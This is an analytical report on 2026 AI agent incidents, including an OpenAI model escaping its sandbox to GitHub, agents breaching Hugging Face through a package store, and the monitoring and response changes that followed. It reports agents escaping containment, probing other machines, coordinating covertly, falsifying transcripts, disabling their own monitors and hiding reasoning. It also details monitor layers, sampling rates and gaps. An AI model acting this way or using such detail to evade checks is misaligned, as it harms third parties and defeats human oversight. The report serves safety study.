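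OpenAI's report does not compare these explanations experimentally, but OpenAI could do so by rerunning the task many times in a sealed copy of the environment. In one version, the surrounding program would repeat the Slack instruction just before the model submits its result. If the model then posted to Slack, a lost instruction would be a good explanation for its choice of GitHub. In another version, the user would ask for a GitHub submission from the start, with the sandbox still closed. The model would have no conflict to resolve and no Slack instruction to forget, so if it still looked for a way out of the sandbox, better retention of instructions would not fix the problem.

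### Permitted steps with a forbidden sum

Suppose a shop asks an agent to sell last winter's coats, which are priced at £100 and cost the shop £60 each. The agent may cut a price by up to 10% without asking. It cuts the price by 10% on Monday, and again each day that the coats don't sell. A reviewer that checks each cut separately would approve the first ten, since each is within the rule, but the fifth brings the price to £59.05, below what the shop paid, and the tenth brings it to £34.87.

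A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can compare the latest price with the first one and with what the shop asked for. A fixed rule against selling below £60 would do this job more reliably and with less computation, but only if someone had thought to write it. Trajectory monitoring is most useful for cumulative problems that nobody has anticipated. For example, an hour of varied attempts to get out of a sandbox is a good reason to stop the agent, even though a single refused connection may be an ordinary network error.

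### The pause and the changes

OpenAI first paused access to the model. This resembled rolling back a canary release, because only a limited group had the model and could do without it for a while. Pausing access would be much harder for a company that had already moved all its customers to a new agent. OpenAI doesn't say how many employees had access or how long the pause lasted.

The company built new tests from the failures it had observed. To test for the GitHub failure, engineers might give each new version of a model a long task, a barrier and a contradictory instruction, and check every attempt to reach the outside. OpenAI reports that improving the model on such tests also made it safer in use, but gives no figures. A model trained to pass tests based on ten incidents may have learned only to handle those ten. Keeping a few incidents out of the training and testing on them afterwards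 would show whether the improvement carries over to other incidents. This bears on thezvi's main complaint that patching each symptom is dangerous, though thezvi accepts repeated trials as a way to find an underlying fault.

After training the model on instructions, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

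OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards". As thezvi notes, that wording suggests there were less serious ones.

### The replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

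This is encouraging but weak evidence. The set was small, and OpenAI published neither its size nor a detection rate. Even if the set had contained 30 serious actions and the monitor had caught every one, the true miss rate could still be about 10% by the rule of three. The replays also didn't match the original runs exactly, partly because models behave somewhat randomly and partly because OpenAI couldn't rebuild each environment perfectly. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay can't test whether the monitor would have caught it misbehaving.

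The people who built the safeguards also already knew about these failures, so the test is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less, so employees may now be using a more permissive monitor than the one in the replay. OpenAI chose the cases and graded the misses itself, and it had an interest in getting a useful model back.

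The examples it gives of low-severity misses are of these kinds:

- starting a second coding agent with fewer restrictions than the job required
- exploring other machines without a good reason, including an unsuccessful attempt to enter some that belonged to colleagues
- trying to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, after several had become stuck

The command in the last example timed out before it took effect. On a production server, a similar command might have taken a service offline. OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded severity. Grading an action by the harm it could have caused would be more useful than grading it by its actual outcome.

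### Monitoring in layers

After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to much more of its work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern was a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its teams then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, or they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. These rules allow an hour between a concern and a pause, which is about as long as the model took to find its way out to GitHub. They would have prevented the upload only if the monitor had detected the search almost at once or people had acted faster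 than required.

By the end of October the system had four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Classifiers that use little compute scan the model's internal activity, and a reviewing model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use behind anything they flag. An investigating agent then reconstructs the flagged cases. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs, to determine whether to alert a person.

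The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers pass, which lets OpenAI estimate how many bad cases they miss. Each bad case in the sample suggests about 20 in all the activity passed. A sample with no bad cases doesn't rule out misses, because even if the classifiers had missed 58, there would be about a 5% chance that none appeared in the sample (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05).

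The reviewing model checks internal coding agents directly, without classifiers screening their work first. It has been doing this at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. An agent that works for hours without reaching either point could do a lot unchecked, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

A live case in September is better evidence than the replay. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an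 order. Shortening that time would therefore help little compared with speeding up detection and decisions.

False alarms still limit when alerts can page staff. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work wait for office hours, and paging is switched off for internal coding agents. The article also reports that an outside test of the system before its expansion found activity that could escape review.

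OpenAI's customers get a more limited version of this monitoring. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. The monitor can stop a conversation only if it can recognise successive requests as part of the same conversation. Otherwise it can at best send an alert, and it does not cover requests through one of the company's interfaces. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review flagged cases, so the customer needs someone ready to respond.

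### How far to trust written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitors read it because it can show a purpose that the actions leave unclear. Ten price cuts might be a misguided attempt to sell coats or a deliberate way around the 10% limit. If the agent has written "several small cuts will avoid the approval step", its reasoning shows that the cuts were meant to get around the limit.

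This evidence is getting less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as reporting a significant decline in monitorability across most lengths of output.

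Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so they don't show how often it would hide unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because the model still has to write down its plan for harder ones.

Less readable reasoning also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Leaving false alarms aside, this could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor detected a smaller share of its bad actions. If Sol took 100 bad actions and the monitor detected 80% of them, Sol would receive 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it took 50 bad actions at the same detection rate,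 or if it took 100 and the monitor detected 40% of them. OpenAI's separate tests, in which Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than Sol, favour the first explanation. Planting known bad trajectories from each model among the tasks and counting how many the monitor caught would help to show which explanation is right.

Lowering a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct can teach it to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning instead of behaving better. OpenAI has observed models doing this, NDTV Profit reports. When a monitor flags a run during training, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data. However, the model may keep earning a reward for the misconduct until someone fixes the task that allowed it. OpenAI researchers had foreseen this risk and co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring models' reasoning valuable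 but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. One is network logs, which would show an upload to GitHub regardless of what the model had written about it. They are less useful for explaining why the upload happened, and they help only if the agent can't tamper with them. In October, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

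### Whether better tests would have been enough

A skeptic could say that OpenAI simply had poor tests. The GitHub upload supports this view, because it happened during an evaluation. OpenAI was measuring how well the model could speed up training, and the model broke out of its sandbox in the same run. If someone had checked the trajectories of such evaluations for sandbox escapes, OpenAI might have found the problem before giving employees access.

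The tests also had to be long enough to expose the model's failures. If a model needs about an hour to find a weakness, even 3,000 clean runs of 20 minutes each provide almost no evidence about longer runs. OpenAI knew that it had trained this model to keep going, so longer tests were an obvious precaution, though they are expensive when a run can last for days.

Even long tests can mislead if the model recognises them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests were useful for choosing between models, but they were a poor guide to how often a given model would misbehave.

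OpenAI is almost certainly right that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Sheahan (2026) similarly argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures appear only in the full range of real use. But this doesn't show that the failures in the July report were of that kind, and at least the GitHub one probably wasn't. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to present early release as a safety measure.

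Real use reveals only the failures that somebody notices. People noticed the July model because it posted in public, and thezvi points out that a model that broke out for some other reason might not draw attention. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor, over five months and tens of millions of coding trajectories, flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they may have missed. But that comparison can't reveal cases that both the monitor and the employees missed.

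Simulations such as the one with 54,000 coding tasks draw on real work without exposing anyone to the consequences. But their tasks come from earlier use, and people will give a new model new kinds of work. It therefore seems sensible to run long tests in a sealed copy first, then give access to a small, closely monitored group. This order matters most for irreversible failures like the GitHub upload.

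## Alerts that did not stop the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sealed environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack software, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents run with so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

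OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised behaviour by agents more than six weeks before the breach, and its responders received two alerts in the meantime. The company describes these events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are the company's accounts of its own failure, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour.

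### Signals and decisions from May to July

The test, called ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could reach the internet itself, which made it the agents' way out. Events ran as follows, with times in UTC:

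1. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in Artifactory, and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. These agents were in training runs, before the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI describes no action in response.
2. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks other machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
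3. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic made Artifactory crash, and an alert followed on July 5. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board.
4. On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Six minutes after midnight, agents were back on the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.
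5. From July 11 to 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories.
6. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was a customer, and it got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.
7. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials in its research systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later.
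8. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and it had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's network access.

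*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar chronology, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. It dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16 instead of July 17, which does not change the outcome. In both versions, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then asked the company whether it was also a victim.

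### How much time the agents had

OpenAI received its first alert on June 27 and took its first containment measures on July 20, 23 days later. Nine of those days came after the breach began. Counting from the internal team's observation in May, the delay was 55 days. All three figures are one day shorter if measured to July 19, when responders began shutting down runs.

By June 27 a tool had detected the activity and people had diagnosed much of it, but they decided to let it continue. Nearly all the delay came from people's decisions, so faster detection would not have shortened the 23 days.

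The agents moved much faster than the people, getting from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run as one system) in less than 13 hours. Anyone who waited until the next working day to respond would have missed most of this.

The July 19 alert shows the same mismatch inside OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its offices. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 and deleted that account after midnight. With more time, the agents might have been able to use the sensor credentials to interfere with the kind of tool that had detected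 them.

The delay also affected the training of a new model. According to Willison, on June 11 OpenAI began training a highly persistent model that could read messages earlier models had left in Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the research agents behind the July events had trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the model rewarded some forms of unauthorised probing, and that this probing became more common as training went on.

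Responders could therefore delete the messages on July 5, but the model would still have the habit of leaving them. If OpenAI had closed the route in late May, the model might never have practised using it, though OpenAI also found agents improvising other channels during training. Ignoring a warning during training can thus do more than prolong one run, because the next model may learn from behaviour the monitors let through.

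### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts through security telemetry, the logs and warnings that its machines produce. The model helped staff separate real signals from routine noise, and a correlation between several signals, rather than any single warning, exposed the breach (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The disclosure appeared on Thursday, July 16, and dates the detection to "earlier this week". Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion at most five days after the agents ran their first command on its machines on Saturday, July 11. It removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also used other AI agents to reconstruct what the intruders had done, and published the details in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

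Hugging Face reacted faster than OpenAI but still too slowly to prevent the theft of data. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi objects to press accounts that could suggest to readers that Hugging Face's AI had fought off the attack, because the attack succeeded. As one of its repairs, Hugging Face made severe signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals from that weekend had waited for someone to read them.

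Hugging Face also had an easier judgement to make than OpenAI. An unknown party running commands on its servers was plainly an intruder. At OpenAI, the same activity came from an evaluation the company had started itself to test whether agents could break into software.

### What counted as an incident

Alarms are normal during a test of hacking ability, so a responder who traces a port sweep to ExploitGym might naturally close the case. This is a guess about what happened, because OpenAI has not published the reasons for the June 27 advice. But tracing an alert to a program does not establish that the program was allowed to do what it did. Each ExploitGym task gives the agent a particular piece of software to attack, and Artifactory was not the target.

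A more useful rule for such tests would raise no alarm about attacks on the assigned target, however aggressive, but would pause an agent after a single unauthorised request to another machine. This rule would probably produce fewer false alarms than a general search for hacking, since agents in these tests are supposed to hack.

On July 5, OpenAI opened an incident but handled the problem as a software fault. Responders found the vulnerability, closed it and told the supplier about it the next day. That was the right way to handle a vulnerability, and the fix worked. After the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed. The attempts were a sign that agents were still looking for a way out, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations the next day.

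The restart should have depended on how the agents behaved. Engineers could have run a few agents on the rebuilt system for a day, watched every request to Artifactory, and resumed the full evaluation only if the agents had stopped trying to get past it. Checking that the old route is shut is a poor test when an agent will spend hours looking for a new one. OpenAI later came to a similar view, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and has since traced it to models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

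### Who owned the alerts

The people who received the three warnings before the breach each saw a different kind of problem. The team in May saw odd behaviour by an agent, the on-call staff in June saw a network scan, and the responders in July saw a crashed service they had to restore. All three cases involved Artifactory, but apparently nobody was responsible for connecting them.

According to OpenAI's account of July 5, the leaders responsible for the response, who were deciding about the restart, did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it a month before that.

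A shared record might have fixed this. If each evaluation had one file for all its alerts, and Artifactory had one too, the July responders would have opened theirs and found the June entry. They would still have had to judge what it meant, but they would have known it was a repeat.

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The companion post, published the same day, accepts slightly more blame by saying they "should have". *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) is harsher, and its summary says that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's chronology differs slightly, dating the explicit advice to let an evaluation continue to June 27.

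OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it used them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs. But OpenAI confirms that they did not run on the evaluations behind the breach. thezvi quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who reported that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default.

The agents with the fewest safeguards therefore also had the least supervision. OpenAI removed safeguards because it could not measure how well a model attacks software if the model refused to do so. That reason does not apply to a monitor that intervenes only when the agent goes outside its assigned task, since such a monitor would not have lowered any legitimate score.

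### Who could stop a run

In June, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required. It is unclear from this wording whether they could have stopped it themselves or could only have recommended that to whoever owned the evaluation. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear before.

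Even with clear authority, stopping a run is uncomfortable. The person who stops it causes a certain and visible delay, while the person who lets it continue takes a risk that usually comes to nothing. A simple comparison helps. If stopping costs c, a real escape costs h, and p is the chance that the escape is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p × h > c, or p > c / h

If a day's pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, and an unstopped escape costs $20 million, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.5%. These amounts are invented, but the ratio would have to be very different to justify continuing on June 27, when responders had already confirmed that the agents were using Artifactory to reach the wider network. The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker counts everybody's losses. Much of the harm from the escape fell on Hugging Face,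 which had no say in the decision, while OpenAI would have borne the full cost of a pause.

One could object that the warnings of May and June stand out only in hindsight. A company testing hacking agents may get hundreds of alerts a month, and it could never finish the tests if it stopped a run for each one. This is a good defence of a responder who overlooks one alert among hundreds, since most alerts are likely to be false alarms.

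The number of false alarms is a weaker defence here because responders investigated the June alert and found that it was real. Frequent false alarms are a reason to check alerts quickly before acting on them, but they have no bearing on what to do once a check has confirmed the problem. Responders may reasonably have failed to foresee an attack on another company, but they did not need to foresee it to recognise that the agents had left their permitted area.

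### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI's August rules allow half an hour to notify staff of a concern and another half-hour to show that a severe alert is false. If no one shows this in time, the default is to pause. The people paged may also end the experiment.

In June, responders apparently asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping the run. Under the new rule, they would ask whether the alert was false. Since they had confirmed the port sweep and the message board, they would have had to pause the run, even if everyone in the room thought the activity was probably harmless.

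That is only true if someone had classed the alert as severe. A port sweep inside a research network might not qualify, and staff would then repeat the old judgement when rating its severity. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which occurred in June. Whether such a list works will depend on how staff apply it to cases that look minor, as this one did for weeks.

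On July 19, the rule would have triggered the pause by 13:03 even if both half-hours had run out. That was an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would have been less useful against a quick act such as the deletion at PocketOS.

The rules also depend on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly, and on tools that can halt all runs of a given type at once. It eventually wants to shut down severe cases without a human decision. A false alarm would then stop a test run, which engineers can restart. The same policy would be much harder to accept for a customer's payment system, because an unnecessary shutdown would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

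Reasoning monitoring is now mandatory for training and evaluation runs in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. On paper, this closes the gap in coverage that left out these evaluations.

### Whether the new monitor would have caught it

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have detected the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may well be true, but the claim has the same weaknesses as the company's earlier replay test. OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor on the kinds of behaviour in this incident, and the company gives no false-alarm rate with the claim.

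The replayed agents were also fairly easy to catch because many wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write such things down, so good results on the July agents may not carry over to it. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) also raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

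The timing is the most awkward part of OpenAI's claim that the new monitor would have sent a page "more than a day" before the breach. That page would have arrived by July 10 at the latest, after OpenAI's staff had already received alerts on June 27 and July 5, neither of which prevented the breach. The page might have come much earlier if the monitor had also covered the training runs in May. As OpenAI states the claim, however, the new monitor would have helped mainly by requiring people to act, rather than by warning them earlier.

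OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, its automated reviewer of single actions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, though OpenAI does not give the number of runs. Catching most actions could be enough to stop an attack that needs several of them. If the reviewer blocked each dangerous action with an independent 80% chance, an attack that needed five would succeed only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But the reviewer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it wrongly allows one agent's action, it will probably allow the same action when another agent copies it, and these agents were sharing their methods on a message board.

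The company also built a new test of how often agents attack infrastructure outside their task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall below 0.2%. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the July events imply. Containment is still necessary, because one agent that gets out can post the route for others.

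A convincing trial would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen. Independent testers could plant agents with various kinds of unauthorised behaviour among ordinary evaluations, without telling the responders which ones or when. They could then measure how long the responders took to stop each planted run and how many harmless runs they also stopped. This would test the people and the rules as well as the software, which was the part that worked in July.

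### Detection and notification in other cases

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on July 20 and announced it publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Other affected parties waited longer to be told. In early September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki where OpenAI's agents had left messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the following day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) describes further sites that independent researchers identified within the week.

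After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified dozens of third parties. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that these cases affected the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *What Also Happened*, thezvi adds access to Australian Medicare data to the cases that emerged after OpenAI's August report, and complains that the company made its disclosures slowly and on Friday afternoons.

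Other organisations had similar incidents. In July, an OpenAI model used real outside accounts and services during an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and OpenAI reports that it contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

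The delays below measure different intervals, so they cannot rank the companies.

| Case | How it came to light | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI's agents) | Hugging Face's monitoring, later an alert at OpenAI | 9 days from the breach until OpenAI recognised its role |
| UK AI Security Institute, July (OpenAI's model) | The institute's security monitoring | About 1 hour from detection to containment |
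| German wiki (OpenAI's agents) | Outside researchers | 1 day from their report to OpenAI's acknowledgement |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Anthropic's disclosure | 3 to 4 months from the earliest evaluation involved to disclosure |
| Sandbox escape, September 20 (OpenAI's model) | OpenAI's monitor | Up to 15 minutes to the alert, 3 more until a person investigated |

In the September case, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluation for 11 days and also paused other use of its most capable models with tools. In June, it had not stopped a single evaluation, even after agents had moved into the wider network. thezvi, usually a severe critic of OpenAI, credits the company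 with responding much faster since the breach.

An escape that the monitor missed would enter the table only when somebody else found it, as happened with the wiki.

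## Finding out why an agent failed

OpenAI began stopping the agents behind the Hugging Face breach on July 19, 2026, but stopping them did not explain why about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. Without an explanation, a company can only block the route the agents took. The breach is unusually useful for studying diagnosis because outside researchers read what the agents had written while they worked, and Hugging Face pieced together what the agents had done to its machines.

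### Six days with the transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free, and they used about $400,000 worth.

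They worked from a copy of the agents' message board and from about 1,300 transcripts. The board had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which together made up over 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, often over many millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

The investigators needed three visits to get the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that leaves out agents that used the board but attacked nobody. It later added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had been in contact with the board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

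Wijk and colleagues trace the attack back to broken tasks. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the agent cannot break into the target by the required method. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found the package store and each other while looking. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night.

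Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples of the analysis by hand but took a while to notice some of its errors. Until their third visit, they themselves mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

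Sol often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make deception look more innocent than it was. It was also an awkward choice of reader because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running Sol. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found involved small experiments and were easy to spot. A careful falsification would have been harder to see, so 7% is a minimum.

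### What the investigation left open

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. None covered OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The report can therefore explain what reason an agent with an impossible task would have to look inside Hugging Face, but not why the model would break in to do so.

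METR had asked for much more access shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal under which outside researchers could run every model involved, search the models' training data and interview staff. They might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at four large companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

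Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI but could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although they state that any important removals are noted in the text. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

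Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know which. Activity had already fallen a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Anyone who saw only the lockout and the end of the attack might overestimate how much the lockout did to stop it.

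### What Hugging Face rebuilt from logs

Hugging Face had to start investigating the attack without the agents' reasoning. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents had run much of the attack from a sandbox at another company. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own server logs.

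Hugging Face then had AI agents go through the combined record, which took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the material looked like an attack and commercial models refused to process it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the passwords in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

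A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems carried a setting that simulates the action without performing it. A log of only the command names would have made the agents look as if they were repeatedly trying to delete things, but the settings make it seem more likely that they were testing what they were able to do.

Hugging Face inferred from this record that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. Both explanations fit the break-in, but they call for different fixes. If agents are after the solutions, a company should lock the solutions away. If they are trying to satisfy a scorer they have misunderstood, removing the impossible tasks and telling agents how scoring works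 would help more.

### What a trace contains

A trace should let an investigator follow a run without this much detective work. Suppose a customer asks a shop's refund agent to "refund the kettle in my latest order". She has bought two kettles, one in January for £30, which she returned, and one in March for £45. A simplified trace might look like this:

| Step | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
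| 1 | 10:02:00 | Read the customer's message | Refund the kettle in the latest order |
| 2 | 10:02:03 | Search for her orders | 2041: kettle, £30, January 8; 2096: kettle, £45, March 2 |
| 3 | 10:02:07 | Open order 2041 | Delivered January 10 |
| 4 | 10:02:10 | Check refund rules for order 2041 | Refunds allowed for 90 days |
| 5 | 10:02:14 | Check returns for order 2041 | Kettle received January 20 |
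| 6 | 10:02:18 | Refund £30 for order 2041 | Refused: already refunded |
| 7 | 10:02:23 | Give £30 in store credit | Done |
| 8 | 10:02:26 | Email the customer and close the case | Sent |

The agent opened the wrong order at step 3. The next two checks succeeded because they were about that order, and the first error message came at step 6. An engineer who looked only for errors might therefore suspect the payment service, which worked correctly. At step 7, the agent made things worse by giving the customer credit for a kettle that the shop had already refunded.

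This trace shows what the agent chose but not why. If it also included the agent's reasoning at step 3, the engineer might learn that the agent assumed the first order in the list was the latest. The shop could then list the newest order first, which would help every later run.

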